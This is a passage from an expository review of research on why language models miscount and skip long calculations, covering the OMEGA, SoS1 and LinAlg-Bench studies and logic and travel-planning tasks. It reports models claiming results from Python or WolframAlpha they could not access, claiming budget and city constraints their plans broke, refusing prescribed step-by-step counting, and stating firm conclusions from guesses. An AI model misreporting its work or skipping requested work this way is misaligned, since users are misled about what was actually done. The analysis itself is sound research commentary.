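Longer reasoning traces were not more accurate. Above capacity, the median trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens when the answer was correct, 2,700 when it was a wrong number, and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Below capacity, token use grew roughly in proportion to the count, at 9 to 230 tokens per letter in six models examined closely. Writing out each letter once would take only three or four tokens per letter, so these models were counting several times. Just above capacity, token use jumped, in one model from 1,400 to 21,000.

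Some models also broke the prompt's instructions by counting in their visible answers so they could do more manual computation. Of 45,287 responses, 1,401 contained step-by-step counting or an explanation.

### Items that a model can tell apart

Reasoning helps much more when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 records in passages from Paul Graham's essays and asked models how many there were. Each record gives a city's audit score in one sentence, for example 86 for Seoul. No city appears twice, so a model can use the names to keep its place. It can keep its place in a similar way when counting chosen words in a paragraph or rows in a table, tasks that later sections cover.

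Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in all twelve pairs of open models tested on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Most pairs were the same model with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, median accuracy at 1,000 tokens fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

Shan and colleagues then looked inside two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, to see how they count. A model that answers directly has to take in all the records at once when it writes the total. Its attention spreads over many records, so its internal signals for nearby counts, such as eight and nine, overlap.

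A reasoning model lists the records one at a time. Just before it writes each city, some of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism) focus on the next record in the passage. In one example with ten records, about 90% of a single head's attention to the records went to the next one. Switching off the heads that do this raised the failure rate for finding the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by 10 points in Qwen and 7 in Gemma.

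The models also keep track of their place without writing numbers. Shan and colleagues used traces that listed cities without numbering them, and replaced the model's internal state at the end of one city with its state from the end of the next. The model then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. The transplanted state holds the city as well as the count, so the model may be tracking which city came last rather than how many it has listed. Either would be enough to keep its place in a list of cities, but in a string of identical letters it could use only the count.

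In this task, Qwen's and Gemma's totals depend on the list written in the trace, whereas many of the traces for identical letters were poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. After the model had finished its list, the researchers erased its internal representations of the records in the passage, and accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the representations of the trace instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

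### Two formulas for accuracy

Shan and colleagues describe direct answers and written lists with different formulas. For direct answers, they treat the model's internal estimate as the true count N plus random noise, and assume that the size of the noise grows in proportion to N. If the noise has a standard deviation of s for a single record, it has one of Ns for N records. The model rounds its estimate to the nearest whole number, so it is right when the noise is smaller than one half. The probability of that is

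2Φ(1 / (2Ns)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For written lists, they assume N separate steps, each of which fails with probability γ, and a further probability α that the model fails for some reason unrelated to the count. The probability of a correct answer is then

(1 − α)(1 − γ)^N

This is the compounding formula with an extra factor. The table shows results from both formulas, using invented values and setting α to zero. The last column uses a higher failure rate per step, which a longer passage might cause.

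| Records | Direct answer, s = 0.1 | Written list, γ = 0.01 | Written list, γ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| 10 | 38% | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 54% |

With three records, answering directly is almost as accurate as listing them first. With twenty, listing them gives the right answer about four times as often, if steps rarely fail. Tripling the failure rate lowers accuracy by six points with three records and by 28 points with twenty, so long passages with many records are the hardest.

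The formula for written lists fits the data fairly well. When Shan and colleagues fitted it to the median accuracies with one count left out and predicted the accuracy at that count, the root-mean-square error was 3.6 percentage points. For direct answers, the error was 15.2 points. The noise formula cannot match the steep fall in accuracy, because noise low enough for nearly perfect answers at three records would still leave about a third of answers right at twenty, where the median was zero.

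A good fit does not prove that the steps fail independently. These passages also had at most twenty records, so it is unclear whether a sudden collapse like the one for identical letters would appear with more records. The formulas do not extend well to longer texts. When the parameters fitted on passages of up to 20,000 tokens were held fixed, the best version was off by 18 points for Gemma-4-31B and 44 for Qwen3-32B on passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

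Some of those failures had little to do with counting. With a single record hidden in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly and 14 times out of 30 when it reasoned. Twelve of the reasoning runs reached the 4,096-token limit, and nine of those were repeating the same phrases.

### Short lists

Many models miscount a bracketed list of fifteen words when they answer directly, even though the items are distinct and the list fits on one line. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and found that they did not make similar mistakes. The common explanations for miscounting are that tokenization splits the words in confusing ways, or that attention gets spread too thin as the list grows, and both suggest that the mistakes should be similar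 across models.

When the correct count was odd, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number instead. In one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. The smaller Gemma 2 9B did not show this pattern. Llama 3.1 usually undercounted, and OLMo 2 repeatedly gave the same few mid-range numbers.

All seven models counted items more accurately in lists of random strings than in lists of common words, even though the lists of random strings took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so this result does not rule out tokenization as a source of error. Still, the tokenization explanation for miscounted letters in "strawberry" may not apply to miscounted words in a list.

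The models usually had the right number internally. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the true count from a network's internal values just before it answered. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe was right 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a control with shuffled labels. The error seems to occur late, when the network turns the count into a digit.

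No single repair for that loss works across models. Adjusting the output of one late layer corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen 2.5 32B, one version of the adjustment corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Dai and Fan used similar probes on six open models with long strings of identical letters. Beyond the models' counting capacity, the early layers still held a weaker signal of the string's length, but no layer they tested held the exact number. A model may therefore give a wrong answer for a short list despite having the correct count internally, but give a wrong answer for a long string because it has no exact count.

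Only one of the seven models in the list study was trained to reason, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It counted 45% of the common-word lists correctly, compared with 70% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B, and had the same trouble with odd numbers. One model is too few to judge reasoning models in general, but reasoning training did not remove the error in this case.

### How many tokens counting needs

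Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that one idealised kind of model cannot produce an exact count in a short trace, whatever method it uses.

In the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, the input can be split at any point into a first and a second part. To produce one token, a BAPO has access to the whole second part but only limited information about the first: a summary of at most *a* bits and up to *b* individual tokens. Both limits stay fixed however long the input is. A problem is easy for a BAPO if this information is always enough to solve it in a single step.

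Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s is easy, because the model only has to track whether the count in the first part is even or odd, which takes one bit. Majority, the problem of deciding whether the string has more 1s than 0s, is hard because the model must track how far ahead the 1s are in the first part, and the number of possible values grows with the string's length.

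Suppose the summary has three bits, which allows eight different summaries. A first part of 20 digits can have anywhere from 0 to 20 ones, so some of those 21 counts must share a summary. Say 9 and 12 do, and the second part is "01". The two full strings then have 10 and 13 ones out of 22 digits, so only the second has a majority of ones. The model gets the same summary for both. It can also look at b digits of the first part, but the proof uses strings in which those digits match. The model therefore gives the same answer for both strings and must be wrong on one.

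Each token in a reasoning trace lets the model look at a few more digits of the string. The proof applies the same argument to every step. If the trace is too short for the string, two strings with different correct answers can match at every digit the model looks at, so the model writes the same trace and gives the same answer for both. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to n, the length of the string. They also construct a method that counts the 1s using on the order of n log n tokens, because a running total in binary has about log n digits. A real model can write a whole number in one or a few tokens, so in practice the two bounds are nearly equal.

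This bound is compatible with the earlier point that a transformer can in principle count in a single layer, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The circuits in the earlier argument can combine all their inputs exactly in one step, while a BAPO can pass only a fixed amount of information across any cut. The bound is a theorem about BAPOs, and it applies to real models only to the extent that they have a similar bottleneck.

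Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on strings of 5 to 101 digits, with 500 strings at each length, half of them with a majority of 1s. With reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three effort settings, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the length of the string. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on strings of 101 digits but was right only about 75% of the time.

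GPT-5.2's failure without reasoning seems odd, since its counting capacity in that mode is 113, but mixed strings may be harder to count than uniform ones. Dai and Fan found that when six open models answered immediately, they got only 10 to 48% of counts right in strings with other items mixed in, even at counts they handled well in strings of identical letters.

Tomlinson and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to write its steps in the answer instead. Some prompts told it only to think step by step, while others told it to go through the string and count the 1s. GPT-5.2 often refused to count one digit at a time or went straight to a wrong total. Its answers were still short, and its accuracy remained poor.

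This is one of the clearest examples of complexity avoidance in counting. The prompt gave the model a correct method, and a string of 101 digits is short enough to count within an ordinary answer. The model also wrote out long methods for the study's two other problems, finding matching numbers and searching a graph. It could almost certainly count the digits, since it solved the same strings when it used hidden reasoning, with more tokens for longer strings. The researchers could not read that reasoning, so they infer from the token use that the model counted.

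Why it refused is less clear. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that majority has an obvious shortcut that the other problems lack, because a model can state a total without doing the work. Training that discourages long, repetitive answers could also lead to refusals, though they didn't test this.

### Counting with distractors

Extra reasoning can also cause models to get a simple count wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant material to questions with trivial answers. In one, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits they have. The answer is two, but the question includes a riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. Other versions add irrelevant Python code.

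The researchers varied how long the models reasoned, and found that Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors better, but tended to treat a simple question as a famous puzzle if the wording was similar. This is almost the reverse of complexity avoidance, because the model replaces a correct one-step method with a longer calculation.

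## Finding the rank of a matrix

*OMEGA*, from June 2025, contains probably the most direct measurement of complexity avoidance so far. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 matrices, which are grids of numbers, and asked for their rank. When the model answered wrongly, they measured how much of its reasoning trace was calculation and how much was conjecture. *OMEGA* also shows how those proportions change as problems grow, whereas Dai and Fan sorted failed counting traces into types.

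### Rank by elimination

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows. A row that is a sum of multiples of other rows does not add to the rank. The standard way to find the rank is Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of each row from the rows below until every row starts with more zeros than the one above. The rank is the number of remaining rows that are not all zeros.

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1, 3), (4, −1, 5) and (6, 0, 8).

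- Second row minus 2 times the first: (0, −3, −1)
- Third row minus 3 times the first: (0, −3, −1)
- New third row minus new second row: (0, 0, 0)

Two rows are left, so the rank is 2. The third row was the sum of the other two all along.

A model that skips the elimination might assume that the rows of an ordinary-looking 3×3 matrix are probably independent, and answer 3. Matrices with entries picked at random from a wide range nearly always have full rank, so this would be a good guess for them, but it is a poor one for *OMEGA*. Two of the sample matrices it prints have four rows, and elimination gives rank 3 for both. In one of them, five times the first column plus twice the second equals three times the fourth, and a dependency between columns lowers the rank just as one between rows does. Such a dependency is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the benchmark's generator seems to be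 designed to include them.

Finding the rank of an n × n matrix takes up to n(n − 1)/2 row subtractions. Together they change up to (n − 1)n(2n − 1)/6 entries, not counting the entries that elimination sets to zero. The table applies these formulas to the sizes that *OMEGA* lists for its first five difficulty levels.

| Level | Rows | Row subtractions | Entries to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
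| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 55 |
| 4 | 7 | 21 | 91 |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 204 |

The entries also get harder to calculate. Fractions appear when the first number in one row does not divide the first number in another, and they tend to get longer from one column to the next.

### Labelling the failed traces

*OMEGA* tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on generated problems from six areas of mathematics, with 100 problems at each difficulty level. It mentions no code interpreter, so the models presumably had to do all the calculations in text. Accuracy was near the maximum on the easiest problems and fell towards zero as they got harder, much as it did on the large puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

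Compounding errors alone could explain the fall. To test this, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1's traces for rank problems it had got wrong and split them at line breaks. They had o4-mini label each piece as conjecture (a speculative statement about the final answer), computation (an explicit algebraic or numerical operation) or other. o4-mini also checked the arithmetic in each computation.

Computation fell from about 65% of the tokens in these traces at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, while conjecture grew. DeepSeek-R1's calculations were more often correct at the higher levels. *OMEGA* concludes that arithmetic errors are not the only cause of the wrong answers, and that the model shows a "reluctance to invest reasoning budget in systematic calculation".

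### Other explanations for the falling share

Calculation can take up a smaller share of a trace but still use more tokens. Suppose a failed trace at level 1 has 3,000 tokens, 65% of them calculation, and one at level 7 has 12,000 tokens, 38% of them calculation. Calculation then takes 1,950 tokens on the small matrix and 4,560 on the large one. At those shares, the number of calculation tokens grows whenever the level 7 trace is more than 1.7 times as long as the level 1 trace. The text of *OMEGA* gives no trace lengths for rank problems, only the general finding that responses get longer with difficulty and then, on some tasks, shorter at the highest levels, an effect better known from large puzzles.

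A model's calculation could grow with the size of the matrix and still fall short of what the problem needs. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that a model's reasoning tokens should grow in proportion to the smallest number of elementary steps that solve the problem. By that standard, going from three rows to nine should multiply the calculation by about 40, and a model that only doubled it would be skipping necessary work. The factor of 40 is too strict, because models re-check small problems several times and so use more than the minimum there. But up to nine rows, token limits are a poor explanation for a shortfall. At 20 tokens per entry, the 204 entries for nine rows take about 4,000 tokens, and even five times that would fit in the 32,000 tokens that Marjanović and Patel allowed the same model for one multiplication.

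The rise in arithmetic accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis covers only wrong answers. If every failure came from a single error, a failed trace with five steps would have 80% of its steps right, and one with 204 steps would have more than 99% right. Measured accuracy would then rise with matrix size even if the model were no better at arithmetic and were not avoiding complexity. Excluding correct answers also makes level 1 an unreliable baseline. If DeepSeek-R1 got nearly all of the three-row problems right, the 65% figure is based on a few unusual traces.

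The labels can also be wrong. According to the appendix, o4-mini received the original problem, the correct answer and one sentence at a time, without the rest of the trace. It could check the arithmetic within a sentence, but not whether the numbers came correctly from the previous step, so a subtraction that starts from a wrong row can be labeled correct.

The appendix also prints the examples of conjecture that o4-mini received. One is a guess: "Alternatively, maybe the problem is from a source where the answer is 14". Another begins a calculation: "Wait, let's check if the determinant is zero or not." This is a sound test, because the determinant, a number calculated from a square matrix, is zero exactly when the rank is less than full. With only three labels, nobody can tell how much of the growth in conjecture was guessing and how much was checking. *Base Models Know How to Reason,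 Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses finer categories that separate self-checking and planning from arithmetic.

Two smaller problems add to the doubt. According to the appendix, the text was cut only at a full stop followed by a line break, not at every line break, so a matrix written over several lines would be merged with the text around it. *OMEGA* also does not report comparing o4-mini's labels with a person's.

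The appendix specifies what counted as conjecture and the matrix sizes up to level 5. It does not give the matrix size at level 7, the number of failed traces at each level or their lengths.

The drop of more than 25 points in the share of calculation still needs an explanation. Slips alone would not obviously cause it, and some of it probably reflects guessing instead of elimination. But the drop doesn't establish "reluctance", because the share would also fall if the model finished the elimination and then spent thousands of tokens doubting the result. Such doubts were common in *OMEGA*, where the model had first reached the correct answer and then changed it in about 38% of wrong responses at the lowest level. Checking whether the conjectures come before or after the elimination is complete would distinguish the two cases.

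### Tests on later models

No published work seems to have repeated the labelling on a newer model's rank traces. The closest test is *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026), which gave ten models nine kinds of problem on matrices with three, four or five rows. The models had no tools and one attempt at each problem, with most answers capped at 8,192 tokens and the rest at 16,384. A language model classified all 1,156 wrong answers by their first error. The researchers labelled 593 of these by hand and agreed with the language model's label on 92.6%.

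The strongest models had no trouble with rank at these sizes. OpenAI's o1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B each solved all 20 five-row problems, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Across all ten models, the failure rate rose from 2% at three rows to 15% at four and 17.5% at five.

Few of the failures were complexity avoidance. Agarwal and colleagues classed only two of the models' 69 wrong answers to five-row questions about rank or nullity (the number of columns minus the rank) as stopping early. In one, Llama 3.3 70B cleared the first column correctly, stated that three rows were independent, and stopped. Three of the remaining rows were multiples of one another, so the rank was 2. The same mistake is possible in the worked example above, because its two lower rows become identical once the first column is clear. A later section describes other models that guess at the last step of a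 method the prompt prescribes.

Avoidance was much more common on determinants and eigenvalues than on rank. (Finding eigenvalues means solving an equation built from a determinant.) Across all nine tasks, the models gave up on the calculation in none of their wrong answers for three-row matrices, about 22% for four-row matrices and about 42% for five-row matrices. Typically, when a model failed on eigenvalues, it set up the right equation, remarked that it was complicated, and then reported results it claimed came from Python or WolframAlpha, although it had no access to either. This happened in 205 of 300 attempts with five-row matrices.

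These results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about DeepSeek-R1. A matrix with five rows falls between levels 2 and 3 in *OMEGA*, and the reported shift extends to matrices of more than nine rows. Most of the ten models were also not reasoning models. But the results show that models can give up more often as a matrix grows, at least on the harder tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how well models carry out the full elimination. Weaker models usually found determinants by cofactor expansion, which breaks a five-row determinant into 60 smaller ones, while elimination needs only ten steps. The researchers told five of these models to use elimination on determinants they had previously got wrong. Mistral Large solved 7 of 26, GPT-4o 1 of 49 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1 of 19. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B solved none.

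In the traces, all five models made no errors through the second step, then failed at the third or fourth, when the first fractions appeared. If DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop at about that point on large matrices, the calculations it did write out would have been the easy ones, which is another reason for them to look accurate. The result also counts against *OMEGA*'s suggestion of steering models towards calculating faithfully, because these five models followed the method but could not carry it out correctly.

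The only other later evidence is anecdotal. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) shows a trace in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, follows a long tangent on a competition problem, then gives an answer while stating that its reasoning does not support it.

### More attempts at the same problem

*OMEGA* also tested whether repeated attempts help, using a different family of problems, which involve counting the ways to distribute a set of letters among boxes of given sizes. An example from the hardest level has 14 letters of five kinds and five indistinguishable boxes, which hold 2, 2, 2, 5 and 3 letters. The models made up to 32 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Success approached 100% on easy problems but was zero at level 6.

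The appendix argues that the hardest problems are small enough to solve in text. It uses dynamic programming, a technique that stores the result of each partial problem so the program never solves it twice. Here a partial problem, or state, consists of the letters still to place and the space left in the boxes. The example has 36 states, which the program solves in 1,059 elementary calls. At an assumed 20 tokens per call, that comes to 21,180 tokens, which fits within the smallest context window among the four models, 128,000 tokens.

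However, the printed program doesn't quite solve the stated problem, because it distinguishes between boxes of the same size, which are indistinguishable in the problem. For example, there is only one way to put an "a" and a "b" into two identical boxes that hold one letter each, but the program returns two. A correct version would need to track more than 36 states, though probably not enough to fill a context window.

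If the answer key came from the same program, the benchmark would have marked some correct answers wrong. That may not have happened, since *OMEGA* reports validating combinatorial problems by exhaustive enumeration, and the models did well on the easy ones.

Even with a sound answer key, a score of zero would not show that the models avoided the work. By the compounding formula, a model with a 1% error rate per step has a chance of 0.99^1,059, or about 1 in 40,000, of completing 1,059 steps without a mistake. Even with 32 attempts, success would remain very unlikely. The researchers labelled traces only for matrix rank, so there is no way to tell slips from guesses on the letter problems.

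### Training on small problems

If models skip long calculations out of habit, more training on short ones might change the habit. *OMEGA* tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model that was not initially a reasoning model, on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems from those levels and from level 3.

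Some of the improvement carried over to the larger problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On the letter problems, accuracy at level 3 was still zero after training.

The benefit disappeared at higher levels, at least in the one problem family for which the text gives figures. In these problems, the model must find the greatest common divisor of two large numbers, for which there is a simple, well-known method. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the training problems came from levels 1 to 4.

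The reward may have discouraged long calculations. Apart from a component for correct formatting, it was an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The settings in the appendix also cap responses at 6,336 tokens and give no reward to unfinished ones. Under these rules, a guess that is sometimes right receives more reward on average than a careful calculation that exceeds the limit. *OMEGA* did not check whether the trained model guessed more often.

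Training raised accuracy on matrix rank by 56 points for ordinary matrices like those in the training set, but lowered it for matrices with a pattern that makes elimination unnecessary. In one example, an entry is 1 if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and 0 otherwise. With four rows and columns, the rows are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), repeated once. The rank is 2, and it stays 2 for larger matrices with the same pattern.

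The shortcut is justified here, so a model that notices it can skip the calculation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 70% of these problems right before training and about 40% afterwards. *OMEGA* suggests that training reinforced a familiar method and made the model less likely to look for a better one. The test had between 20 and 50 problems, so the drop is at most 15 answers.

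## Testing sums of squares, logic formulas and travel plans

The labels in *OMEGA* show how much of a failed trace was conjecture, but not which step of the method the conjecture replaced. That step is easier to identify when the prompt lists the steps in order. *SoS1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave models five steps for testing a polynomial and found that some skipped the last and longest step and guessed the result.

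### Sums of squares

A polynomial is a sum of terms, each a number times powers of its variables, such as 2x² − 4xy + 4y². We can show that this one is never negative by rewriting it as x² + (x − 2y)², since a sum of squares cannot be negative.

Changing one coefficient breaks this. The polynomial 2x² − 6xy + 4y² equals 2 at (x, y) = (1, 0), 4 at (0, 1) and 0 at (1, 1), but it equals −2 at (3, 2), so it is not a sum of squares.

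We can answer the question with a symmetric matrix instead of searching for the right point. The diagonal entries are the coefficients of x² and y², and the other two entries are each half the coefficient of xy. The rows are (2, −2) and (−2, 4) for the first polynomial, and (2, −3) and (−3, 4) for the second. Each polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, which for a 2×2 matrix means that the diagonal entries and the determinant are all nonnegative. The determinants are 8 − 4 = 4 and 8 − 9 = −1, so only the first polynomial is a sum of squares.

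Polynomials of higher degree need a larger matrix, with extra rows for products such as x² and xy. Several matrices can then describe the same polynomial, because x²y² is both x² times y² and xy times xy. The polynomial is a sum of squares if any of these matrices is positive semidefinite. Finding such a matrix means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that mathematicians normally leave to software.

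Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². The models had to say whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, so showing that it is never negative was not always enough.

The most detailed of three prompts prescribed these steps:

1. Reject the polynomial if its degree is odd, or if the highest power of a single variable has a negative coefficient.
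2. Look for negative values by checking the constant term, trying points and seeking the minimum.
3. Try to write the polynomial as squares.
4. Check for special cases, such as polynomials of degree two, where "never negative" and "sum of squares" mean the same.
5. Build the matrix and test it, and if that fails, solve the semidefinite program.

Li and colleagues tested eleven models on about 340 polynomials with two to ten variables. Roughly half of the full collection are sums of squares, so guessing gives about 50%. The models got 54 to 64% of their valid answers right when asked the plain question, and 67 to 81% when given the five steps. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 81%, but gave valid answers to only 234 of the 340 problems. Its score is 56% if the missing answers are counted as wrong.

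### Skipping the matrix step

Li and colleagues call the models "lazy" at step 5. The models often guessed from the earlier steps instead of working through the matrix or the semidefinite program, especially on long and complicated polynomials such as those in Test Set 5.4a. That set has 35 polynomials, built from matrices whose eigenvalues range from 1 to 10¹². The table shows the five-step prompt results for the three models that Li and colleagues name.

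| Model | Skipped step 5? | Correct, valid answers (%) | Correct, all problems (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 77 | 76 | 34.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 79 | 52 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70 | 69 | 95.0 |

They don't count how often each model skipped the step. They also say that o1-mini and QwQ skipped it on simpler problems, where skipping may be correct. If the degree is odd, step 1 already answers the question, and in one printed response o1-mini rightly stops there.

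Skipping steps did not obviously reduce accuracy. o1-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3, though the two models differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on their own collection of polynomials. It scored 70% and took 1.8 seconds per problem, which leaves little time for matrix calculations. A model therefore seems able to get much of the score from the easy steps and how the polynomial looks.

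The test sets also make lucky guesses hard to spot. Every polynomial in 5.4a is a sum of squares, so a model that tries a few points, finds no negative value and answers yes will get all of them right. Li and colleagues attribute o1-mini's improvement on six of the harder sets to steps 2 and 5, but the correct answer is yes throughout those six, so a model that had only become more likely to answer yes would also have improved.

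In another printed response, o1-mini had to decide whether a polynomial of degree four in five variables is a sum of squares. It noted that the leading coefficients were positive and evaluated the polynomial at three points, getting 66.89, 6.52 and 2.037. At step 5 it called the matrix calculation "impractical" by hand, then concluded that the polynomial is a sum of squares. This was a guess, because positive values at three points do not show that a polynomial is never negative, and a polynomial that is never negative may still not be a sum of squares.

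o1-mini was probably right about the work involved. Such a polynomial needs a matrix with 21 rows, and eliminating one of that size means calculating up to 2,870 entries. That tests only one of the many matrices that describe the polynomial. The prompt made matters worse by asking for rows for all products up to the full degree, when half the degree is enough, which raises the number of rows to 126. *SoS1* mentions no code interpreter. Declining the calculation was therefore defensible, and the unjustified part is the firm conclusion. An honest answer would have been that the first four steps left the question open.

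### Logic formulas

Malek and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, generated problems whose size they could adjust. Larger problems are more tedious but no harder to understand.

In the logic-evaluation task, a formula joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "is equivalent to". The model must choose, from four assignments of true and false to the statements, the only one that makes the formula true. The method is to evaluate the formula from the innermost brackets outwards. A formula's depth is its maximum number of levels of nesting.

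The formulas grow quickly with depth. Under the generator's rules, each part above the bottom level has an average of 0.8 × (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1) = 1.48 parts directly below it. The sizes in the second column of the table follow from this average. The accuracies cover formulas with 16 and with 8 different statements. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Depth | Average parts | o1 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
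|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 8 | 69 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.77–0.78 |
| 12 | 340 | 0.35–0.43 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.35–0.38 |

With error margins of up to 0.13, the three models are indistinguishable at depth 12.

Accuracy could fall this way even if the model guessed only at the very end. Suppose a model evaluates every part for all four assignments, which takes about 276 steps at depth 8 and 1,350 at depth 12, and picks an option at random if it makes a mistake. An error rate of 0.14% per step matches o1's average at depth 8. At that rate, the compounding formula predicts an accuracy of 0.37 at depth 12, close to o1's score. Since compounding errors could explain the fall, the evidence for shortcuts has to come from the models' responses.

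In one problem, the formula had the form "thrilling and (a very long expression)". Only option D made "thrilling" true, so D had to be the answer, and there was no need to evaluate the rest. o1 looked for such a simplification but misread the brackets, taking the formula as "(thrilling and …) or (dark or thrilling)". Under that reading, both C and D were correct. The problem allows only one correct option, so o1 should have rechecked the formula, but it answered C.

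Malek and colleagues got a clearer example on a related task, when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, to pick the negation of a formula from four options. It replaced the long parts with "complex formula", wrote "This is extremely complex, but I'll focus on the overall structure", and chose option B because its structure looked right. Gemini 2.0 Flash got partway through a similar problem, wrote that it could not choose confidently and that the question might contain an error, and answered A.

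Looking only at the overall structure works for short formulas. To make each wrong option, the generator alters the correct negation at two random places. If a model compares only m of the N parts, it misses both changes with probability of about

r = (1 − m/N)²

and the wrong option still looks right. If the model then picks at random among the options that look right, its accuracy is

(1 − (1 − r)⁴) / (4r)

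The negation formulas are smaller, averaging about 9, 29 and 85 parts at depths 4, 8 and 12. For a model that compares eight parts, the formula gives these results:

| Depth | Parts, N | Chance that a wrong option looks right, r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 85 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

A model using the shortcut does the same work at each depth, but that work covers a smaller share of the problem as depth increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.62 and 0.82 at depth 12, so it must have compared far more than eight parts on most problems. GPT-4o's scores of 0.35 to 0.40 are closer to what the shortcut would give.

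One set of negation results looks faulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.15 at depth 4, which is below chance, but 0.68 to 0.82 at depth 12. It is more likely that its answers were misread than that the model fails only on the easy formulas.

### Travel plans

The travel task lists cities, the connections between them and the price of each connection by each mode of transport. The model must plan a trip between two given cities that visits at least a set number of different cities and stays within a budget.

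Malek and colleagues set the budget by building a route first. Their program starts in a random city, takes the cheapest connection to a city it has not visited, and repeats this until the route has enough cities. The last city becomes the destination and the total price becomes the budget. Every problem therefore has a solution, so any answer that a problem is infeasible is wrong.

Anyone who starts from the given city and always takes the cheapest connection will find that route again, unless two prices tie. For a five-city trip, this means picking the lowest price from a list four times. The models did not know that the program had used this rule to set the budget, but it is a natural one to try first.

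GPT-4o tried two routes from Greensboro to Minneapolis on a budget of $68. The first cost $129, and the second cost $69 and visited four cities instead of the required five. GPT-4o then answered that no feasible plan existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried several plans for another trip, including one that cost $226, and gave up, writing that the constraints made it challenging.

Trying a few routes makes sense when few exist. With ten cities and five to visit, there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to choose and order the three stops between start and destination. The generator includes each connection with probability one half, so about 21 of those routes exist. With twenty cities and eight to visit, about 104,000 exist. Five random attempts cover about a quarter of the routes in the small problem and about 0.005% of those in the large one.

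Malek and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. o1 solved 100% of the small problems and 75% of the large ones, DeepSeek-R1 90% and 5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and 10%, and GPT-4o 34% and 0%. A second set of results, apparently for single attempts, includes o3, which solved 55% of the small problems and 75% of the large ones. Each figure is based on 20 problems, so o3 may not actually be better at the large problems, but its accuracy did not collapse on them.

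In other failed answers, the models claimed to meet constraints that their plans broke. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned a trip from Charlotte to Chicago with legs of $16, $32, $22 and $43 and gave the total as $93, within the $100 budget, but the legs add up to $113. The appendix gives the corrected total as $103, which is also wrong. GPT-4o listed four cities but claimed five, and in another plan a Claude model reached five by counting Lexington twice.

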